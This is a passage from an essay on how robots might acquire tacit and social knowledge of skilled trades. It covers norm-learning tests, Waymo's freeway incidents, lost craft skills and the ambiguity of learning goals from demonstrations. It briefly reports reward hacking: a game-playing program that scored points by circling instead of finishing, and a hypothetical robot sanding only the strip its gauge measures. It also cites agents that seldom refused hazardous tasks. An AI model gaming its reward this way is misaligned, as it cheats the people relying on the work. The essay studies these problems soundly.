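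This fits Collins's first premise well, since the difficult part was recognising what the situation counted as. But training can supply some of that recognition. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to generate a hint about the norm from each scene, and with these hints Gemini's compliance rose to 50.2%. Some of the norms also concern manners more than understanding. Without help, the three models never washed the dishes they had used, but many people also leave dishes unwashed when they know they should wash them.

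### Joining an unfamiliar group

These tests use norms that a model could have read about. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 newly invented ones, such as an unusual way of queueing or a door that only some people may use. A newcomer enters a simulated café or shop where five to nine others are going about their business. If anyone breaks the hidden norm, a red cross briefly appears on them. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and must then finish new tasks without breaking it.

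Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. People scored 88.0%, but this overstates how well people typically did, because Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each score is the best of about four people. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm, it succeeded in 90.7% of attempts, so its main difficulty was finding out the norm.

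The results contradict Collins and Thorne's claim that language models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions. Nobody had written about these norms, yet Claude inferred enough of them to succeed more than half the time. It did nearly as well in a different layout, at 51.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these scores may already understate what current models can do.

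The models' beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that nobody could move near members of another group. It then saw others do so 173 times without a penalty, but revised this rule only after receiving a penalty for one of its own moves. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with their own mistakes.

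The models needed to take part, at least in the limited sense of acting and getting penalties, whereas Collins might have expected people to need this and models to learn from observation. This weakens the hope that a robot could learn a workshop's customs from film of people following them. It fits better with Turner's view that interaction and correction can explain what Collins calls collective knowledge. A real workshop would be harder, because its customs change and a worker who breaks one gets no red cross and may hear nothing from the foreman until the end of the week.

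### Driving in traffic

Driving is the best real test of the argument so far. According to Lowney, Dreyfus and Collins both said that computers would never drive, Dreyfus because of the skill involved and Collins because of the social knowledge.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This is strong evidence against the prediction. The cars could not complete so many journeys through city traffic without coping with drivers who edge forward at junctions, wobbling cyclists and pedestrians who can't decide whether to cross. Either the cars have acquired some social knowledge, or driving requires less of it than Collins supposed.

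Fortune also reports that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Over that many miles, chance can't explain the difference. But crash rates measure safety, and a safe car can still be inconsiderate, for example by waiting too long at every junction and infuriating the drivers behind it.

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) quotes the state's motor vehicle department describing "recurring incursions" into such zones. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic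 break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold other vehicles back.

The construction closure may not have been a failure of social judgement, since the cars may have misread the cones or relied on an outdated map. The traffic break is closer to what Collins had in mind. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normally fine, but this one was a patrol car signalling everyone to stay behind it. Yet the convention isn't tacit, because California's driver handbook explains traffic breaks and includes the rule against driving past the patrol car. As with the norms in Zhao and colleagues' simulated tasks, the problem may have been recognising that a written rule applied.

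The incidents show that a very good average can hide repeated failures in unusual situations, where Collins would expect a machine to struggle. They don't show that the cars are worse than people in such situations. Human drivers also drive into closures, and a fair comparison would need to count how often they do so per mile. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions in the construction zone.

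Waymo's response to the ban is also relevant to whether machines take part in society. The ban covered only California, but the company stopped freeway rides in all five of the areas where it offered them, out of 13 in total (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second such halt of the year. A regulator punished the company for its cars' behaviour, and the company can now correct every car at once. No individual car learns from the punishment, but the company and its cars together do something like learning from it.

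Waymo's staff can also guide a car remotely in ambiguous situations, help that a human taxi driver seldom needs. By the standard that Collins and Ribeiro applied to the bread machine, some of the social knowledge behind a ride may belong to the staff.

Waymo's success isn't due to imitation alone, either. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo trained a simulated driver on more than 100,000 miles of human driving. Imitation worked well in easy situations that the recordings covered. Adding reinforcement learning, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, cut failures in the hardest situations by over 38%. The experiment doesn't describe the cars now on the road, but it suggests why a robot in a skilled trade may also need more than recordings. Collisions are easy to penalise, but nobody has an equally simple penalty for a repair that the customer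 will find shoddy.

### Changed standards and lost skills

Even a robot that judges well today will need to keep learning as practices change. Some changes are easy to pass on because a committee writes them down. Until 2004, electricians in Britain used black for the neutral wire and blue for one of the live wires in a three-phase supply. The new code made blue neutral and black live. A robot that copied recordings made before the change could kill someone, but it could be told about the new code in one sentence. It would still have to work out which code an older building followed, and some buildings contain both.

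Other changes start as disagreements within a trade. In the mid-twentieth century, British builders routinely repaired old brick walls with cement mortar, which was strong and set quickly. Conservators came to believe that hard cement traps damp in soft old bricks and damages them, and they went back to lime. A robot trained on 1960 film of a respected bricklayer would therefore learn a repair that many conservators would now want to remove, and more film from the same period would only make it repeat that repair more consistently.

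By the time conservators wanted lime, few builders still knew how to use it, and much of the craft had to be relearned. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied how a skill can disappear. The weapons designers they interviewed relied on judgement gained by working with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design stopped and nobody trained successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Later designers would have the documents and know that a bomb was possible, but they would have to reinvent part of the work.

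Something like this later happened with a material in American warheads code-named Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government no longer knew how to make it, because officials had kept few records in the 1980s and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. When a new plant repeated the old process, the material came out wrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory explained in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009) that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential. Modern cleaning removed it, and the original workers hadn't known it mattered.

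Film of the original workers would have helped with the steps they carried out, but it would not have shown the impurity. Recording a trade before its last practitioners retire is still worthwhile, because a later apprentice or robot could start from their movements. But with only a recording, there would be no practitioner to step in if a technique were used on the wrong wall.

Robots could also make such losses more likely. If they take over the simple jobs, such as a tailor's hems and buttons, apprentices lose the work they learn from. Twenty years later, there may be too few experienced people to notice that the robots' standards are out of date. A company could reduce this risk by keeping some routine work for apprentices, though it would then save less money from the robots.

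## Demonstrations as a way to specify what a robot should do

A company that keeps enough skilled people to check its robots' work still has to tell the robots what work it wants. Engineers call this a specification, and it may be a set of rules, a reward (a score for how well the robot did), an instruction or a demonstration. If workers can't put their knowledge into rules, the obvious alternative is to demonstrate the work. A demonstration also covers things that nobody would think to write down. For example, an engineer who rewards a sanding robot only for smooth boards has left out keeping the edges square and leaving the bench alone, both of which a recording of a skilled worker would include.

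But the recording doesn't show which parts of the behaviour matter, what the sander would do in other conditions, or whether the sander was doing the right thing.

### Twelve passes or a smooth board

Suppose a sander works on boards that all start with a roughness of 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Each pass lowers the roughness by 0.4 micrometres, and the sander always makes 12 passes, so every board ends at 6 − (12 × 0.4) = 1.2 micrometres. An engineer records 500 boards and trains a policy to decide after each pass whether to stop.

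The rules "make 12 passes" and "sand to 1.2" both predict every decision in the recordings, so behaviour cloning would give them the same loss, even with another 500 boards from the same stack. The rules differ on a board that starts with a roughness of 8. A robot that counts passes will stop at 8 − 4.8 = 3.2, nearly three times as rough as it should be, while a robot that sands to 1.2 will make (8 − 1.2) / 0.4 = 17 passes.

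The engineer could find out which rule the sander follows by handing over a board with a starting roughness of 8 micrometres and counting the passes. But other rules also fit the 500 boards. The sander might be removing a fixed 4.8 micrometres, or sanding until the roughness is a fifth of its starting value. Worn sandpaper that removes only 0.3 micrometres per pass would help distinguish these rules.

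| Rule | Board at 8, fresh paper | Board at 6, worn paper |
|---|---|---|
| Make 12 passes | 12 passes, ends at 3.2 | 12 passes, ends at 2.4 |
| Remove 4.8 micrometres | 12 passes, ends at 3.2 | 16 passes, ends at 1.2 |
| Sand to a fifth of the starting roughness | 16 passes, ends at 1.6 | 16 passes, ends at 1.2 |
| Sand to 1.2 | 17 passes, ends at 1.2 | 16 passes, ends at 1.2 |

On the rougher board, the last two rules differ by only one pass, so a miscount could hide the difference. A board starting at 12 would be a better test, because one rule gives 24 passes and the other 27.

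The recordings show at most what the sander considered acceptable, so recording more boards can't establish whether 1.2 is right for a particular customer. All 500 boards may have gone to a furniture maker who varnishes them. A customer who plans to stain the wood may want it rougher, because very smooth wood absorbs less stain. The engineer could record boards for that customer too, which would give the policy a second target. But the next customer might want a table that looks old, and the engineer would have the same problem again.

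### Going on in the same way

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a similar difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has learned to count in twos writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and insists that this continues the series in the same way. The answers up to 1,000 fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". Any set of past answers fits infinitely many rules that give different next answers. The sander's boards, for example, also fit "make 12 passes on boards below 7 and 40 on rougher ones".

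A learner can usually avoid such a rule, which nobody would consider, by preferring simple ones. But this preference doesn't favor "sand to 1.2" over "make 12 passes", which is at least as simple, especially for a robot that has a counter and no roughness gauge.

Wittgenstein thought people agree about how to go on because they share a training and a practice, and Collins's argument from socialisation builds on this. The more modest consequence for an engineer is that past boards are not enough, so something else, such as an assumption, a question or another kind of evidence, has to narrow down the rules.

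### Working backwards from behaviour to a goal

"Sand to 1.2" is more useful than a pass count because it describes what the sander is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover such goals by looking for a reward that would make the demonstrator's behaviour the best possible. The robot then pursues that reward in its own way. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out all the rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. These always include a reward of zero for everything, since no behaviour is then better than any other.

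Sensible rewards can be ambiguous too. Suppose the sander gains 10 points for a board that ends at 1.2 or smoother, and each pass costs c points in time and effort. After n passes, the total is

10 − cn if the board is smooth enough, and −cn if it isn't

On the recorded boards, 12 passes is the best choice for any c between 0 and about 0.83. On a board that starts at 12, the best choice depends on c. At 0.1 points per pass, the 27 passes add up to 2.7 points and the board is worth sanding. At 0.5, they add up to 13.5 and it is better to leave the board alone. The recordings therefore don't show when a board is too rough to be worth sanding, which an experienced sander would know.

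Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can fit the data equally well even when the data is unlimited, and analyse when this affects what the machine does next. In the sanding example, confusing 0.1 with 0.5 does no harm if no board starts rougher than 8, because even at 0.5 points per pass, 17 passes come to only 8.5 points.

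The ambiguity shrinks if the learner can choose what to watch. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that can change how actions affect the situation can recover the reward as fully as theory allows from a few experiments. When only certain situations are available, picking the most informative one each time works nearly as well as the best possible plan. An engineer could therefore give the sander a rough board and then some worn sandpaper, instead of recording 500 similar boards.

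A person can also narrow down the reward by saying what matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a robot arm that carried a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If somebody guides the arm along a curve, they may want it to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or do both, or they may simply prefer a curved path.

The robot described each moment with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the mug and the laptop. A language model read the person's instruction and marked which of these numbers mattered. If s is the situation, ℓ the instruction and r the learned reward, training added a penalty based on

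Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

where mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same situation with number j altered at random. The penalty is large when the reward changes in response to something irrelevant. In simulation, this method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that gave the instruction to the reward network without marking anything. On the real arm, the movements it chose fell short of the best available ones by 44.8% less.

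People's instructions can be as ambiguous as their movements. When the instruction was only "Stay away", a language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested what the person had probably meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time, but Hwang and colleagues used only six simple preferences, each about the distance to one object. Engineers had also chosen the 19 numbers beforehand. If they had left out the roughness of a board, the language model could not have marked it as important.

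### Separating goals from mistakes

These methods need some assumption about how well people pursue their goals. Hwang and colleagues, like many researchers, treat the probability of a course of action as proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. If each pass reduces the reward by 0.1, the total is 8.8 for 12 passes, 8.7 for 13, and −1.1 for 11. The sander should then make a thirteenth pass about 90% as often as stopping at 12, but should stop at 11 only about once for every 20,000 times they stop at 12. This assumption allows for occasional slips, but not for a mistake that the sander makes every time.

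Suppose the sander wants to reach 0.8 but has a sore shoulder and always stops 0.4 short, at 1.2. This sander also makes 12 passes on a board that starts at 6 and 17 on a board that starts at 8. However many boards the engineer provides, the behaviour will fit both a goal of 1.2 and a goal of 0.8 with a sore shoulder.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the person's wishes into actions, including all their biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π, where

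p(R) = π

Any reward is compatible with the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The sander might want smooth boards and be good at making them, or want nothing and move out of habit. The sander might also want rough boards but always choose the worst action for making them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of these explanations doesn't help an observer find the right one. Two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, turn a skilled sander who wants smooth boards into a hopeless one who wants rough boards, so the absurd explanation is hardly more complicated than the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than an accurate one, which would need a long account of real human biases. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. A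 machine therefore needs "normative assumptions" about people, which it can't get from observing them.

The argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, and it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. In a workshop, nobody would believe that the sander wants rough boards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and infer that people share normative assumptions. The sore shoulder is more worrying because it's plausible, and the easiest way to find out about it is to ask the sander.

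Robot developers already supply assumptions of this kind, usually by having somebody judge the results. Because people scored π*0.6's attempts, the robot didn't have to treat its operators' hesitations as part of the goal. In the experiment with the plate of tomatoes, the researchers described the task separately, so their system didn't take the operators' many failures as the goal. Neither result shows that a robot can tell a mistake from a goal by watching, since both relied on people to make the distinction.

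### Cues that accompany the right action

A policy can also go wrong even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the policy's camera view includes the dashboard, it can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. But when the policy is driving, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained without the dashboard in view drives better because it has to use the view through the windscreen.

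This problem, called causal confusion, occurs when a learner relies on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. de Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving experiment that compared two policies, one with a record of the car's recent path and one without. The policy with the record was better at predicting what the expert driver did, but when it drove, it covered a little over half the distance the other policy did and had nearly twice as many collisions. The surgical policy that kept closing the instrument's jaws because they were already closed had the same problem.

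De Haan and colleagues first train a single network that can work with any selection of its inputs. With a pass counter and a roughness gauge there are four possible selections: both, either one alone, or neither. With 20 inputs there are more than a million, so training a separate network for each would be impractical. The computer then looks for situations where the selections disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. On a board at 6, the counter and the gauge both lead the robot to stop after 12 passes, so the computer doesn't need to ask. On a board at 8, they disagree after the twelfth pass, and one answer from the sander is enough. This method needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which asks the expert about the situations a policy gets into. If no expert is available, the robot can try the different selections and see which works best, provided somebody has defined how to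 measure success.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied a closely related problem on a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or right, according to a written instruction. In the demonstrations, purple cups always went left and green cups always went right, and a blue towel lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. One policy succeeded in every test that kept these combinations. In 40 tests that mixed them up, for example by asking for a green cup to go left, it always placed the cup according to its color and the background, and never on the side the instruction asked for.

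The researchers then retrained the policy with a method called task scrubbing. They trained a second network to predict the task from the images alone, while also training the policy to process images in a way that makes this prediction fail. The policy can then no longer reliably infer the task from the images, so it relies more on the words. After retraining, it succeeded in all 40 mixed-up tests and in 97.5% of the familiar ones. The real-robot results come from one training run per condition, and the method doesn't always work. In one of three simulated runs with π0.5, the policy still followed the visual cue about 90% of the time.

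Scrubbing also requires someone to know which signal the robot should follow. In this experiment, that was clearly the instruction. A robot learning from a sander gets no instruction about when to stop, and an engineer might not know whether the sander was responding to a dark streak in the wood as a sign of resin or whether the streak was a coincidence.

Gerigk and colleagues also found that different networks learned different things from the same demonstrations. In two simulated tasks filmed from two very different angles, π0 and π0.5 followed the camera angle instead of the instruction in 99% to 100% of the mixed-up tests. A much smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, but it completed only 10% of those tests. To tell what its recordings have specified, a company therefore has to test the network it trained on them as well as examine the recordings.

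### What to add to a demonstration

Each of the following additions rules out some explanations that demonstrations leave open, and they tend to supply different kinds of tacit knowledge.

| Addition | What it might settle about sanding | Kind of knowledge it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations | Whether the sander goes by the count or the surface | Relational and somatic |
| Corrections while the robot works | How to recover after pressing too hard near an edge | Somatic |
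| Spoken reasons | That these boards are for varnishing | Relational |
| Explicit limits | That the dust extractor must be on | Relational, and collective standards that somebody has written down |
| Comparisons of finished boards | Whether this customer prefers 1.2 or 2.0 | Collective, and somatic judgements that people can't describe |
| Questions when the robot is unsure | What to do about a streak of resin | Depends on whom the robot asks |

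Varying the demonstrations helps only if the relevant features vary. Gerigk and colleagues could have added another thousand demonstrations with purple cups in front of blue towels without improving how the policy interpreted the instruction. A demonstration with a green cup in front of the towel would have been more useful. Engineers therefore need some idea of what might mislead the robot, and experienced workers are good people to ask because they have seen apprentices make similar mistakes.

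Corrections show the robot what to do in situations its own actions have created. Welte and Rayyes think they are most useful for tasks with a long series of decisions, and less useful for choosing a single grasp. A correction can also be ambiguous. If the sander takes over after the tenth pass and makes two more, the correction still fits both "make 12 passes" and "sand to 1.2". The absence of a correction is hard to interpret too, because the sander may have approved of the stroke or may have been looking at something else.

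A short spoken reason can settle a question that dozens of boards would leave open, as the remark about the laptop did for the robot arm, though somebody may have to ask for it. "It's smooth enough" is an honest reason, but it doesn't include the number 1.2, so the robot still needs boards or measurements to learn what the sander means by smooth.

A person doesn't need to be skilled at sanding to give a preference comparison. A customer can run a hand over two boards and choose one, even if neither the customer nor the sander could say what makes it better. If the customer prefers a board at 2.0 to one at 1.2, the engineer learns something that no recording of the sander contained. However, Hwang and colleagues note that each comparison provides at most one bit of information, equivalent to a single yes or no, and that learning one reward this way often takes thousands of comparisons.

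Comparisons can also lead to causal confusion. If the rougher board also happened to be darker, the robot might learn to prefer dark wood. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes research that found this problem in three robot learning tasks, even with many comparisons. As with demonstrations, the remedy is to vary the feature that matters independently of the others, for example by offering the customer two boards of the same colour that differ in roughness.

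Having the robot ask when it is unsure would save people the most time, since it wouldn't interrupt them on ordinary boards. But the robot has to recognise when it is unsure. If it is still considering both the 12-pass rule and the 1.2 rule, it will ask when they disagree on a rough board. If it has already settled on counting passes, it will spoil the board without asking. The right person to ask depends on the question. The sander can explain how to treat the resin, but only the customer can say whether a visible streak is acceptable.

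### Safety limits and requests for help

Robots most need explicit limits where a demonstration would be dangerous to make, such as when a colleague puts a hand under a sanding disc. Early tests suggested that language models were poor at enforcing such limits. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 test with 450 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, in which agents refused only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that many agents in a later test noticed a hazard but didn't then make a safe plan. In a third test, prompting agents to think about safety made them safer but worse at finishing the job.

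A robot could get a perfect safety score by doing nothing, so it makes sense to measure safety and success together. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) does this in several settings, including simulated robot arms. It distinguishes tasks that an agent completes safely from tasks where the agent fails and does something hazardous. All the agents it covers had trouble completing complex sequences of actions safely.

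Google DeepMind has since tested a newer model on limits of this kind. Its *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes robots that use two models. A reasoning model plans the job and sends each step in words to an action model, which moves the robot. The action model can also write out what it's about to do, such as picking up a bottle with the right hand, so that people can inspect the plan. With this arrangement, the reasoning model can apply written limits by holding back a step, even if the action model learned that step from hundreds of demonstrations.

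In July, Hansen and Xu (2026) announced the latest reasoning model in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. They report large gains on two kinds of safety test, where it outperformed its predecessor and other leading models. One measures whether the model follows physical constraints it has been given, for example that each of the robot's arms can lift only 10 kilograms, so it needs both for a heavier box. The other measures how well it detects people nearby. In a trial with a humanoid robot, the model stopped the robot when a person came near and restarted it only once the area was clear.

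The company also introduced a test called ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. A robot would need these abilities to ask about the streak of resin. But a robot can predict with confidence that it can sand a board safely and still lack information about whether the customer wants it sanded.

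The new model can also find important moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, which is about half a sanding pass if a pass takes two seconds. The model was less good at judging how far a task had progressed. It assigned 57.4% of video frames to the correct stage out of five, compared with about 20% for guessing. A sander partly judges a surface by touch, and a video may not show the difference between 1.2 and 1.6 micrometres.

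Google DeepMind doesn't present any of this as a substitute for ordinary machine safety. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about the previous model, the company says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and recommends several layers of protection, including physical ones. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model in safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage, which would seem to include a good deal of carpentry. A workshop would still need guards and an emergency stop that work regardless of the model's output.

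### Copied shortcuts and incomplete rules

A common objection to learning from demonstrations is that robots will copy people's bad habits. A sander who finds the dust hose awkward may unhook it as soon as the foreman leaves. A policy trained on the recordings will learn to work without the hose, because behaviour cloning copies the unhooked hose along with the careful stroke. Fine wood dust can harm the lungs of people working nearby, and it can also catch fire. Recording more sanders won't help if most of them unhook the hose too.

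Companies can remove unsafe recordings only if somebody notices them. A head-mounted camera may never point at the hose. Dangerous habits are also hard to spot in a recording because they usually cause no harm. A joiner might reach past a spinning blade 5,000 times without an accident, giving a policy 5,000 successful examples to learn from.

The usual reply is that written rules have gaps too. Workers sometimes protest by following every rule exactly, which slows the job drastically because the rules leave out the judgement that the work normally depends on. Rewards also have gaps. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that learned to get a high score in a boat-racing game by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. A robot rewarded according to a roughness gauge might sand only the strip that the gauge measures.

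This reply is correct, but each method is still better for some things. A written rule is better for the dust hose, because the rule is short, applies to every board and matters most in an accident that nobody wants to demonstrate. A demonstration is better for the pressure near an edge, which no rulebook describes well. When the two conflict, it's reasonable to follow the written limit.

Before relying on the limit, the company should find out why workers ignore it. If they detach the hose because it drags across the board and leaves marks, a robot that keeps it attached will produce marked boards, and the hose needs a better mounting. Some shortcuts are part of the skill. A sander who skips the medium paper may have learned that a particular timber doesn't need it, and a robot that always used all three grades would waste time. An engineer could test this by sanding some boards with the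 medium paper and some without, and having people compare them.

### Who should judge the result

The sander who gave the demonstrations can judge whether the robot does what they meant to show it, but is a poor judge of their own habits. The customer should decide whether the finish suits its purpose, since a finish of 1.2 may be wrong for them even if every sander would choose it. But most customers won't notice faint scratches that will show once the wood is varnished, so an experienced finisher should also look at the boards, preferably one who didn't train the robot.

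Neither of them should have the final say on safety. A customer might accept a cheaper board from a robot that works without dust extraction, because other people breathe the dust. The people who work near the robot and whoever is legally responsible for the workshop should have a say in the safety limits. Workers near the robot will also notice dangers that a test may not cover, such as a robot that stops safely for anyone who walks up to it but swings a long board round without warning.

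The engineers need to know which of these people objected, because each objection requires a different change. If the customer finds the board too smooth, the robot needs a new target, and more training on the same sander's work won't help. If the finisher finds scratches, the robot may need better demonstrations or more practice. If a colleague complains about the dust, the company should stop the robot until somebody reconnects the hose.
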